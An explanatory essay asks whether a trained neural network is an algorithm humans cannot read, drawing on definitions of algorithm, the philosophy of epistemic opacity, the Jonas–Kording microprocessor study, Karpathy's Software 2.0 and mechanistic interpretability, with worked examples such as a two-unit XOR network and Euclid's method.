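# Whether a trained neural network is an algorithm that humans cannot read

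## What a trained network consists of and what counts as an algorithm

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic operations. In a process called training, a computer gradually adjusts the constants in those operations until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody chooses the constants by hand. These networks recognise faces, predict how proteins fold and, as language models, write text and computer code.

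Someone with a trained network can print out all of its numbers and every step of its arithmetic, and still be unable to tell from the printout how the network does most of what it does. Some people conclude that a trained network is an ordinary algorithm in a form that humans cannot read. Others answer that it follows no instructions at all, or that a description nobody can use should not be called an algorithm. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know something about what the printout contains and what mathematicians and computer scientists have meant by "algorithm".

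### Weights, layers and the forward pass

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own constant, called a weight, adds up the results, adds another constant, called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The output is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which are both called "weights" from here on.

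Units sit in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. A network with three layers is therefore a chain of three functions, f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))) (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016, *Deep Learning*, chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*). One run through the whole chain is called a forward pass. The layers before the last one are called "hidden" because the training examples show what the last layer should produce, but not what the earlier layers should do.

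Without the fixed curve, any number of layers could be replaced by a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A single linear layer cannot do this. When the first input is 0 the output has to rise with the second input, and when the first is 1 it has to fall, but a linear formula has only one fixed multiplier for the second input. The best such a formula can manage, if squared error is the measure, is to output 0.5 every time. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give a solution with two hidden units:

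```
h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
h2 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2·h2
```

The first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second gives one less than that count, or zero if no inputs are on. The output layer subtracts twice the second unit's value from the first's, so the output is zero when both inputs are on. The network has nine weights. The hidden layer has four multipliers and two added constants, and the output layer has two multipliers and one added constant, which is zero.

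Now multiply everything that goes into h1 by 0.37 and everything that goes into h2 by 2.9. For any positive number c, relu(c·z) = c·relu(z), so the two activations become exactly 0.37 times and 2.9 times what they were. The output layer can undo the change, with multipliers of 1/0.37 ≈ 2.703 and 2/2.9 ≈ 0.690:

```
h1 = relu(0.37·x1 + 0.37·x2)
h2 = relu(2.9·x1 + 2.9·x2 - 2.9)
y  ≈ 2.703·h1 - 0.690·h2
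```

Here are all four inputs, run through both versions:

| x1, x2 | h1, h2 (whole numbers) | y | h1, h2 (rescaled) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.37, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.37, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0.74, 2.9 | 0 |

(With multipliers rounded to three decimals the rescaled outputs are off by less than 0.001. The exact fractions give exactly 1 and 0.)

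The two versions give the same output for every pair of input numbers, not just these four, and any other pair of positive scaling factors would also have worked. But someone who saw the rescaled weights first would have trouble recognizing "count the inputs that are on and cancel a pair" in 0.37, 2.9, 2.703 and 0.690. Real networks resemble the rescaled version. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville remark that the usual training method would not normally find clean whole-number weights like theirs, and that its result depends on its starting values, which in practice are small random numbers.

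### Tokens, attention heads and the writing loop

Language models such as GPT use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote out a complete transformer language model, including its training and use, in under 50 lines of pseudocode (a notation for human readers, between mathematics and computer code). They compare this with a self-contained implementation of about 2,000 lines in the programming language C.

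A transformer works on tokens, which are mostly words or common pieces of words such as "ing". Using single letters would make the sequences very long. "My grandma makes the best apple pie." has 36 characters but only seven words. Using whole words would require an enormous vocabulary, and the model couldn't represent a word outside it. Each token has an identifying number, which a table of weights maps to a vector (a list of numbers). The model adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The layers then repeatedly update the vector at each position, using two kinds of component.

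Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the current position a head multiplies the vector by one set of weights to get a "query" q. At each position t in the text so far it uses two more sets to get a "key" k<sub>t</sub> and a "value" v<sub>t</sub>. It then computes

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values with the α's as proportions. A position whose key lines up well with the query contributes a lot; the others contribute little. Later positions contribute nothing, since the model masks them out, and so a prediction never draws on the text it is supposed to predict. Many heads run side by side, each with its own weights, and one more matrix of weights combines their outputs.

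MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers are small networks like the one in the two-input example, with one hidden layer and a smoother curve in place of relu. They work on each position separately. Both kinds of component add their result to the vector already there instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the same exponentiate-and-divide step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

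A forward pass produces only probabilities. To generate a paragraph, a short loop runs the pass on the text so far, draws one token at random according to the probabilities for the next position, appends it, and runs the pass again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, τ, controls the draw. The loop raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, so τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a τ near zero makes the loop nearly always pick the most likely token. The randomness comes from this loop, since the forward pass as Phuong and Hutter define it yields the same probabilities every time for the same text and weights.

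### What people wrote and what training left behind

In those 50 lines all the weights together appear as one symbol, θ. The training algorithm's job is to find values for it. For each text in the training data, the algorithm runs a forward pass and computes a "loss": the sum, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

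$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathrm{loss}(\theta)$$

The number η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. (Working systems use refinements of it.)

People wrote this algorithm, and a student can read it in an afternoon. It contains nothing about grammar, chess or arithmetic. People also wrote the forward pass as a template, with θ left open, and they wrote the loop that draws tokens. What no person wrote is the computation that results once billions of particular numbers stand in the place of θ. "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put it. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the internal mechanisms of trained networks.)

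The word "algorithm" can refer to any of these things. An engineer who says that the algorithm behind a language model is public and simple may well mean gradient descent or the transformer architecture, and be right. The dispute is about the computation in the trained weights, which differs from the training algorithm even in the two-input example. Gradient descent on squared error could produce the rescaled network, although no step of gradient descent involves counting.

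### Function, program, algorithm

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever method produces them. If we consider only on-off inputs, a four-row table completely specifies the two-input network's function. A program is a complete set of instructions that a particular kind of machine can carry out. An algorithm is more specific than a function and usually less specific than a program, and it is the hardest of the three to define.

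An algorithm is more specific than a function. A network with h1 = relu(x1 − x2), h2 = relu(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2 also gives the right answer on all four inputs, but it measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting. Most people would call that a different method for the same task, whereas the rescaled network uses the original method with awkward constants.

For the line between algorithm and program, Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses Euclid's ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. One version works by repeated subtraction:

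```
while y ≠ 0:
    while x ≥ y:
        x := x - y
    z := x;  x := y;  y := z
output x
```

Another asks directly for the remainder on division, which programmers write as "mod":

```
while y ≠ 0:
    z := x mod y;  x := y;  y := z
output x
```

With x = 544 and y = 119, the remainder version finds the remainders 68, 51, 17 and 0, in that order, and outputs 17. The subtraction version passes through the same numbers but needs nine subtractions: four to bring 544 down to 68, one each for the next two remainders, and three to bring 51 down to 0.

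According to Seiller, the subtraction and remainder versions are different but related algorithms. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is not true, because a program can find remainders by long division instead. Seiller formally defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of stages joined by arrows, with each arrow labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if one can build the program by replacing each arrow with working code. A single program therefore implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others, so asking for "the" algorithm of a program assumes a level of detail.

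The best-known list of requirements is Donald Knuth's, in *The Art of Computer Programming*. An algorithm must stop after a finite number of steps, and every step must be precisely defined (a recipe's "dash of salt" is not precise enough). It has zero or more inputs and one or more outputs. Its operations must be effective, meaning basic enough that someone with pencil and paper could in principle do them exactly and in finite time. Knuth calls a procedure that meets every condition except the first a "computational method". Euclid's construction for finding a common measure of two line segments is an example, because it runs forever if the lengths have no common measure. Knuth defines a program as a computational method written in a computer language.

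Knuth's list does not require that an algorithm be understood. He annotates the steps of each algorithm, but he says the comments are for the reader's benefit and specify none of its actions. He later includes simplicity and elegance among the things that make an algorithm good. He even counts a procedure for deciding whether White can always win at chess as an algorithm, though it is so slow that nobody alive will see its answer.

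Logicians have tried to define algorithms more rigorously. In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), Gurevich writes, "There is more to an algorithm than the function it computes," and describes step-by-step algorithms by three postulates. First, an algorithm has a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next. Second, the states are abstract mathematical structures, so it doesn't matter how a machine stores them. Third, each step depends on only a bounded part of the state. What counts as one step varies with the level of description, and Gurevich allows even matrix multiplication to be a single step. In *What is an algorithm?* (2011), he doubted that anyone could yet define algorithms in full generality, arguing that the notion keeps growing, much as the notion of number grew to include fractions and complex numbers.

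In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Moschovakis (2000) objects to identifying algorithms with machines of any kind. His example is mergesort, which sorts a list by sorting each half and merging the results. Two short equations define it, and they are enough to prove a limit on the number of comparisons it needs without specifying which half to sort first. Different compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) will order the two sorts differently and so produce different machines. There is no more reason to call one of these machines mergesort than another, so Moschovakis takes the algorithm to be what the equations define and treats the machines as implementations. Gurevich replies that such equations are useful for analysing an algorithm but leave out how the computation proceeds.

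For trained networks, the two logicians' disagreement matters less than the fact that neither sets a limit on length. Gurevich assumes informally that a finite text can explain any algorithm, but he means explaining the notation, and the text can be any finite length.

In the broad sense, an algorithm is any finite, definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs, whatever its length. In a narrower sense, it is a procedure described briefly and generally enough for people to understand it and pass it on, and which many programs can implement. Euclid's method and mergesort are algorithms in both senses, which is probably why the difference caused no trouble for so long. A list of several billion weights fits the broad sense but not the narrow one. Seiller grants that one could formally treat a network's sequence of matrices as an algorithm, but thinks this conflicts with the notion mathematicians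 have worked with, and proposes using shortness to distinguish the cases.

### Levels of description, and two ways to test a part

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr published a scheme that helps clarify much of this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it to neural networks. Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the method, including how the machine represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level concerns how the method is physically realised.

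In the two-input example, "report whether exactly one input is on" belongs to the computational level and "count, then cancel a pair" to the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the multiplications by particular weights and the chips that perform them at the implementation level. On that reading, rescaling the network changes only the implementation, while switching to the network that measures differences also changes the algorithm.

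They add that researchers formally know essentially everything about a network's implementation level. Researchers lack knowledge of the other two levels, the computational and the algorithmic. They do have an advantage over biologists, however, because they can read every activation exactly and alter any of them during a forward pass.

Two such alterations are standard. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's activity, for instance by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher records a component's activity on one input, inserts it into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Ablating h2 in the counting network makes the outputs for the four inputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is a plain count, so h2 must be the part that cancels the count when both inputs are on. Patching the value of h2 from the run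 with both inputs on into a run with one input on gives −1, which the intact network never outputs for any of the four inputs. Interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, which makes some results hard to interpret. Apart from rounding, both tests give the same results on the rescaled weights.

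## How an unreadable algorithm differs from an unknown one and an unexplainable one

A reader can have every weight of the rescaled two-input network and still not see that it counts. Having the text of a procedure is therefore different from being able to read it, and whether a short account of the procedure exists is a separate question. People who call neural networks "black boxes" can mean that the text, the ability to read it, or the short account is missing.

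A procedure is unknown to people who do not have its text. It is unreadable to people who have the full text but cannot work out from it how the procedure does its task. It is unexplainable if no account much shorter than the procedure shows why it gives its outputs.

A procedure can be unexplainable because no short description of it exists, rather than because nobody has found one yet. Take a table that gives a 0 or a 1 for every setting of eight on-off inputs. It has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rows, so there are 2<sup>256</sup> such tables. In any fixed notation there are fewer than 2<sup>200</sup> descriptions shorter than 200 binary digits, and each can describe at most one table. Fewer than one table in 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 72 quadrillion, therefore has a description that short. Filling in the rows by coin flips will almost certainly produce a table that nobody can summarise. Even a child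 could still understand how that table works, because using it only requires finding the row for the given inputs and reading off the digit.

A short description is not necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understanding as closely related to compression, but they add that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file.

### Some procedures compared

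Suppose a company compiled Euclid's method and later lost the source code. It still has the file of machine instructions, which tell the processor to load a number, divide, copy, and jump back unless the remainder is zero. The procedure is not unknown, because the file contains everything the processor needs. Only the names and comments the programmers wrote are missing. Most people cannot read such a file, but a specialist can, and would probably need only minutes for a program this small. The three-line version with "mod" is a short account of the same procedure. For a program with millions of instructions, the specialist might need months, or give up.

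A secret scoring formula is nearly the opposite case. US courts use the COMPAS program to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its owner keeps the formula secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow. People with access to the formula could probably read it.

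Outsiders have to guess the formula, and they can guess wrongly. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of it. They found that the score did not seem to depend linearly on the defendant's age, although its creator had said it did. The news organisation ProPublica had also assumed a linear dependence on age when it concluded that the score depended on race. After subtracting a curved age component, Rudin and colleagues found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. Their age component is itself a hypothesis, which would have been unnecessary if the formula had been public.

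Disclosure does not always help the person concerned. In Austria a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the firm should hand over the mathematical formula and the customer's value for each factor. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recognises a right to an explanation in such cases, but holds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to count as one. According to the Court's press release, *Automated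 credit assessment* (2025), an adequate explanation might, for example, tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

*Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that experts have mathematical methods for condensing a formula into something consumers can follow, and that the Court rules this out by denying access to the original formula. A formula can indeed be unreadable to a customer and readable to an expert. But holding that the formula is insufficient, as the judges did, does not forbid anyone to disclose it. A firm that claims a trade secret must also show the relevant information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

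Nobody knows what method a brain uses to recognise faces, and whether brains follow algorithms at all is disputed. Almost everyone can pick out a friend in a crowd, but no one can write down how they do it. Nobody has a complete record of a human brain's connections and what each of them does to a signal. People cannot yet tell whether they could read such a record, or how short the best account of it would be.

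Chess endgame tables are harder to classify. For positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, computers have worked backwards from every checkmate and recorded the result of best play. A player with the table looks up the positions that follow from each legal move and picks the best move, so we know how the method works. For some endings, people also have short rules that explain the entries. For example, when a pawn is advancing to promote and no other piece can interfere, the defending king can catch it if he can step inside a square whose side is the pawn's remaining path. But the table also contains forced wins more than 500 moves long, and strong players have found no principles that explain them.

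Still, the chess table is not like the coin-flip table. The rules of chess and the program that works backwards fit on a few pages, and together they generate every entry. That is a very short description of a gigantic table, and it explains why the entries are correct. It does not explain why one rook move wins and the move to the next square only draws, except by running the search again. Training stands in a similar relation to a network's weights. The training program, its data and its random starting values produce every weight, but someone who knows all of them may have no idea how the finished network does its task. (The data can also be larger than the network, so this description need not even be short.)

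If a company withholds a trained network's weights, outsiders can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Publishing the weights gives outsiders what the company's own engineers already had, but those engineers could not read most of it either.

| Procedure | Is the text at hand? | Can a reader work out how it does its task? | Does a much shorter account show why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program without its source | Yes | Specialists can, with effort | Yes |
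| Secret scoring formula | Only for the company | Probably, with access | Probably |
| Brain recognising a face | No | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Table filled in by coin flips | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Chess endgame table | Yes | Yes | For some endings |
| Network with published weights | Yes | Only for small parts of it | In dispute |
| Network with withheld weights | Only for the company | Only for small parts, with access | In dispute |

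The two rows for networks differ only in who has the text. Asking companies to open their models is therefore a different project from trying to understand those models, though both are called transparency.

### Where writers on opacity place a trained network

Philosophers usually discuss these matters as "epistemic opacity". Doboszewski and Elder trace the term to Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 applied it to computer simulations in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". In 2009 he made the definition relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone who does not, at that time, know every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. A billion-step simulation and a large trained network are both essentially opaque to humans under this definition.

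Humphreys later identified a kind of opacity more specific to networks, which he called "representational opacity", according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). The features that a network's internal states stand for may not match any familiar concept in human language, and in 2017 Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some of these features are permanently unknowable. Humphreys also wrote that people do not know the relevant details of the algorithm that updates a network during training. Taken literally, this is wrong about gradient descent, which is a one-line rule, but it is more plausible as a remark about what happens when a computer applies the rule millions of times.

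Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy makes a procedure unknown, technical illiteracy makes it unreadable to some people, and scale makes it unreadable even to experts. A trained network is opaque through scale, because the mathematics of optimising a huge number of quantities at once does not match the way people reason. A withheld network is also opaque through secrecy, and to most of the public it is opaque for all three reasons. But Burrell's list has no separate category for unexplainable procedures. A huge procedure would count as opaque through scale whether it had a neat summary that nobody had found or no summary at all.

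In 2020 Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, set secrecy and illiteracy aside in order to concentrate on systems that puzzle even their skilled creators. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, in the form of high-level rules.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code brings that algorithm about.
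- Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, with its actual hardware and data.

An algorithm that is known, readable or explainable is not necessarily all three. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, perfect knowledge of the algorithm and the code will not reveal the error.

Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle, since programs leave logs that people can study afterwards. Checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and even a reader who finished would not necessarily know how the steps work together or how much each contributed.

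Creel finds that a trained network can have one kind of transparency and lack another. Someone with the weights and an input image can trace the response of each neuron to the final classification, so for smaller networks people know, in a sense, how the code carries out the algorithm. They do not know why the network classifies the image correctly, or how the learned "algorithm" (Creel's quotation marks) produces the result, so the network lacks functional transparency. Saying that a network lacks functional transparency is close to calling it unreadable, but leaves open whether it is also unexplainable.

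Programs that people wrote by hand can have the same defect. Creel discusses climate models, to which programmers add "kludges", local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in the theory. After enough of them, the program may no longer follow the algorithm in its documentation. Doboszewski and Elder find a related problem in simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The opacity of neural networks is therefore partly an old problem, although the programmer who added a kludge once knew its purpose.

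Creel also shows how a short account can explain a single output without describing the method that produced it. A tool called LIME fits a simple linear formula to a classifier's behaviour around one case. For a diagnosis of flu, it may give reasons such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". A doctor can use that list, and an absurd symptom on it might expose a fault. The list is roughly right about nearby cases, but the original system weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and never builds a linear formula from a few discrete symptoms.

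In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish not understanding a network's predictions from not understanding how its weights changed during training. They call the second "learning opacity" and point out that even designers with full access to the training process lack this understanding. They compare training to complex systems in nature and attribute the opacity to sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback in the updates, and sensitivity to the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. But learning opacity does not determine whether the finished network is readable, since a person could understand the two-input network perfectly without knowing which random numbers its training began with.

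*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an explanatory gap between a network's low-level mechanisms and abstract descriptions of its behaviour, and discusses whether science may have to relax its demand for explanations. Doboszewski and Elder think science can do so in some settings. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes that makes images of black holes, collects data faster than its teams can analyse them. An image published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could shorten the delay, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may rely on an opaque method where they can check its results independently with other methods. Durán (2025) also argues that trust in an algorithm can be justified without transparency. One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that a research team used to identify baricitinib, an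 arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19 symptoms.

These are good arguments about trust, but they do not help settle the dispute about algorithms. Someone can have excellent reasons to rely on a procedure they cannot read, as most people do with a pocket calculator.

### A chip with nothing hidden

If unreadable and unexplainable are different conditions, some procedures should have a good short explanation that competent people fail to extract from complete data. Jonas and Kording (2017) give an example in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I, as though it were a brain.

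An earlier project had removed the chip's casing with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the transistors connect. The resulting simulation tracks every wire and 3,510 transistors, produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours of an animal and applied standard neuroscience methods to them.

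They knew what a successful analysis would have to find, because electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the relevant parts, such as the arithmetic unit, which combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

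One method, similar to ablating components of a network, was to damage the chip and see what failed. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while the remaining 45% or so made no difference. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection with any game, so it would be misleading to call the ones that only Donkey Kong needed "Donkey Kong transistors".

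Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. The switching rates of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals matter, but finding them does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

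The 6502 has a short, layered account that undergraduates can learn, yet several respectable methods failed to recover it from perfect data. Failing to find an account of a neural network is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The 6502 is also weak evidence that a network does have such an account, because engineers built the chip out of adders and registers, whereas nobody put such parts into a trained network, and it may not contain anything like them.

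The experiment also had limits. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the researchers analysed only the first seconds of each. They did not control which instructions the chip was executing, and thought damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they had. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have looked for one. Their conclusion was therefore about neuroscientists' current methods, and they did not claim that the chip was impossible to understand. People who study neural networks are better placed because they can choose any input and alter any activation, but they have no textbook diagram to check their answers against.

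### Unreadable to whom?

An engineer with a circuit diagram can read the 6502, but two researchers who confined themselves to the methods of neuroscience could not. One could therefore object that "unreadable" means nothing until someone says who is reading and with what tools. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI sometimes treat opacity as a property of a system and sometimes as a feature of the situation people are in when they deal with it.

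The word "unreadable" is meaningful even though, as the objection says, it depends on the reader. Humphreys included a reader in his definition, and Burrell's technical illiteracy is a condition of people, not programs. Whether something is too heavy to lift also depends on who is lifting, but a loaded lorry is too heavy for anyone.

For large networks, the reader should be an expert who has all the weights, ordinary computers and limited time. Creel discusses a similar condition by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A language model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications to process one token, which would take a person about 32 years working nonstop at one per second. A computer can do them in a moment and print every intermediate result, but an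 expert with those billion correct numbers would still not know why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

Whether an algorithm is unknown, unreadable or unexplainable depends on people in different ways. Weights that a company withholds are unknown to the public, though not to the company, until it publishes them. Whether the weights are readable depends on the reader's training, tools and time, and the answer could change if AI systems did the reading. Whether they are unexplainable depends much less on the reader, because even the most skilled reader can't write a short description of a typical coin-flip table. People can still disagree about what counts as an explanation, as the chess table illustrates. But showing that a network is unexplainable requires an argument that no suitable explanation exists, not just a record of failed attempts.

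In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges sketches such an argument as a prediction about more advanced systems. If training produced a system as efficient as possible, with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of what it does would be the entire system, and no person could take in a large one. This conclusion depends heavily on nothing being wasted. The rescaled two-input network does not meet that condition, since most of the digits in its weights have nothing to do with its task. Larger networks allow the same rescaling wherever they use relu, so the raw length of their weights overstates how much there is to explain, though this alone does not show by how much.

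Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they succeed on inputs outside their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. That gives researchers in the field a reason to hope the principle is true, but it is not evidence for it.

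## The case that the weights are already a program

People who say that a trained network is a program usually mean only that it is a complete set of instructions for a machine. The architecture settles which operations take place and in what order, the weights supply every constant, and a computer does the rest without anyone having to fill a gap or use judgement. The rescaled two-input network, written out as code, is an example:

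```
a = 0.37*x1 + 0.37*x2
if a < 0: a = 0
b = 2.9*x1 + 2.9*x2 - 2.9
if b < 0: b = 0
output 2.703*a - 0.690*b
```

Most programmers would call this a program, if a badly commented one. In practice engineers keep the weights in a separate file, so someone might answer that the file is mere data and that the program is the software that loads it. But anyone can paste the numbers into the code, as above, and a network with billions of weights then becomes a very long program with no data file. (A Python script is also just data to the software that runs Python.)

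### Software 2.0

The best-known statement of this view is *Software 2.0* (2017) by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla. Software 1.0 is code that a programmer writes line by line, and Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network. Karpathy imagines a space of all possible programs, in which a programmer writing code picks out one point. With a neural network, people instead state a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and write an architecture, which defines a region of that space. Training then searches the region for a program that works.

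In Karpathy's comparison, the training data and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the compiled file. When a network fails on some rare kind of case, its developers add more labelled examples of that kind and train again, instead of rewriting code by hand.

Karpathy called the weights code but did not think this made them readable. He reported that writing weights by hand is "kind of hard (I tried)", and that it is very hard to tell how trained networks work. He expected that in many applications people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

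One advantage he listed bears on Knuth's requirement that an algorithm must stop. A typical forward pass takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever the input, so it cannot get stuck in an endless loop. Programmers often cannot guarantee this for ordinary software.

In a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy kept this scheme and added Software 3.0. Earlier networks each did one fixed job, such as sorting images into categories. A language model's task depends on its prompt, so the prompt, usually in English, also works as a program. According to the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he described the language model at an April 2026 event as an interpreter of its prompt, and neural networks as running "virtualized" on ordinary computers. On this view, the weights are a program that runs on the chip and a machine that runs the prompt, much as the Python interpreter is a program that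 runs scripts. Anyone can read the prompt, so the dispute is about whether people can read the weights.

Karpathy's more recent project *microgpt* (2026) seems at first to count against this view. It is a 200-line Python file that trains a tiny language model on about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones. Karpathy writes that the file holds the "full algorithmic content" of the task and calls the model's 4,192 weights its knowledge. If those 200 lines contain the whole algorithm, the weights would seem to contain none of it.

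But the 200 lines are the same before and after training. At the start, the model does no better than guessing among 27 tokens (the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name). After 1,000 training steps, its loss has fallen from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which is equivalent to guessing among 11. Only the 4,192 numbers have changed, so the improvement must come from them. What they hold determines what the machine does at every step, even if we call it knowledge, as people who think an algorithm has to be brief will prefer to.

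### The parts of a compiled binary

The compiled file in Karpathy's comparison is usually called a binary, and the company that lost its source code for Euclid's method was left with one. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a large binary, which means working out what the program does and how from the file alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), by Chris Olah, a co-author of the earlier paper, sets out the comparison part by part.

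The architecture corresponds to the processor, which carries out whatever instructions it receives. A language model's architecture takes little code to implement. In *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023), Karpathy described Llama 2 70B as two files, one containing 140 gigabytes of weights and the other about 500 lines of C to run them. Nicholas Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* runs the older GPT-2 with about 3,000 bytes of C.

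The weights correspond to the instructions, though each weight is only part of one. A machine instruction specifies an operation and what to apply it to. In a network, the architecture fixes the operation (multiply, then add), the weight's position in its table determines where the input comes from and where the result goes, and the weight's value is the number the input is multiplied by.

Activations correspond to a running program's memory, and single neurons, or particular combinations of them, correspond to variables. Olah points out that a line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to people who don't know what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers usually have no variable names, so they have to divide the memory into meaningful pieces and invent a name for each.

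Voss and colleagues did something similar with InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. They used feature visualisation to produce an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly, and they treat this image as an automatic variable name. Once the neurons have names, some of the weights make sense. For example, the weights into one neuron favour windows in the upper part of an image and wheels below them, so the neuron seems to detect cars. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah stressed that such pictures are only names. The weights define "car" in terms of windows, wheels and car bodies, and anyone who doubts the definition of "wheel" has to go back another layer, if necessary to the input.

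A neural network has no obvious counterpart to source code. Software engineers write a plan, then write source code, and then compile it. Training goes straight from the goal to the weights, and in Olah's words "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that counterpart after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

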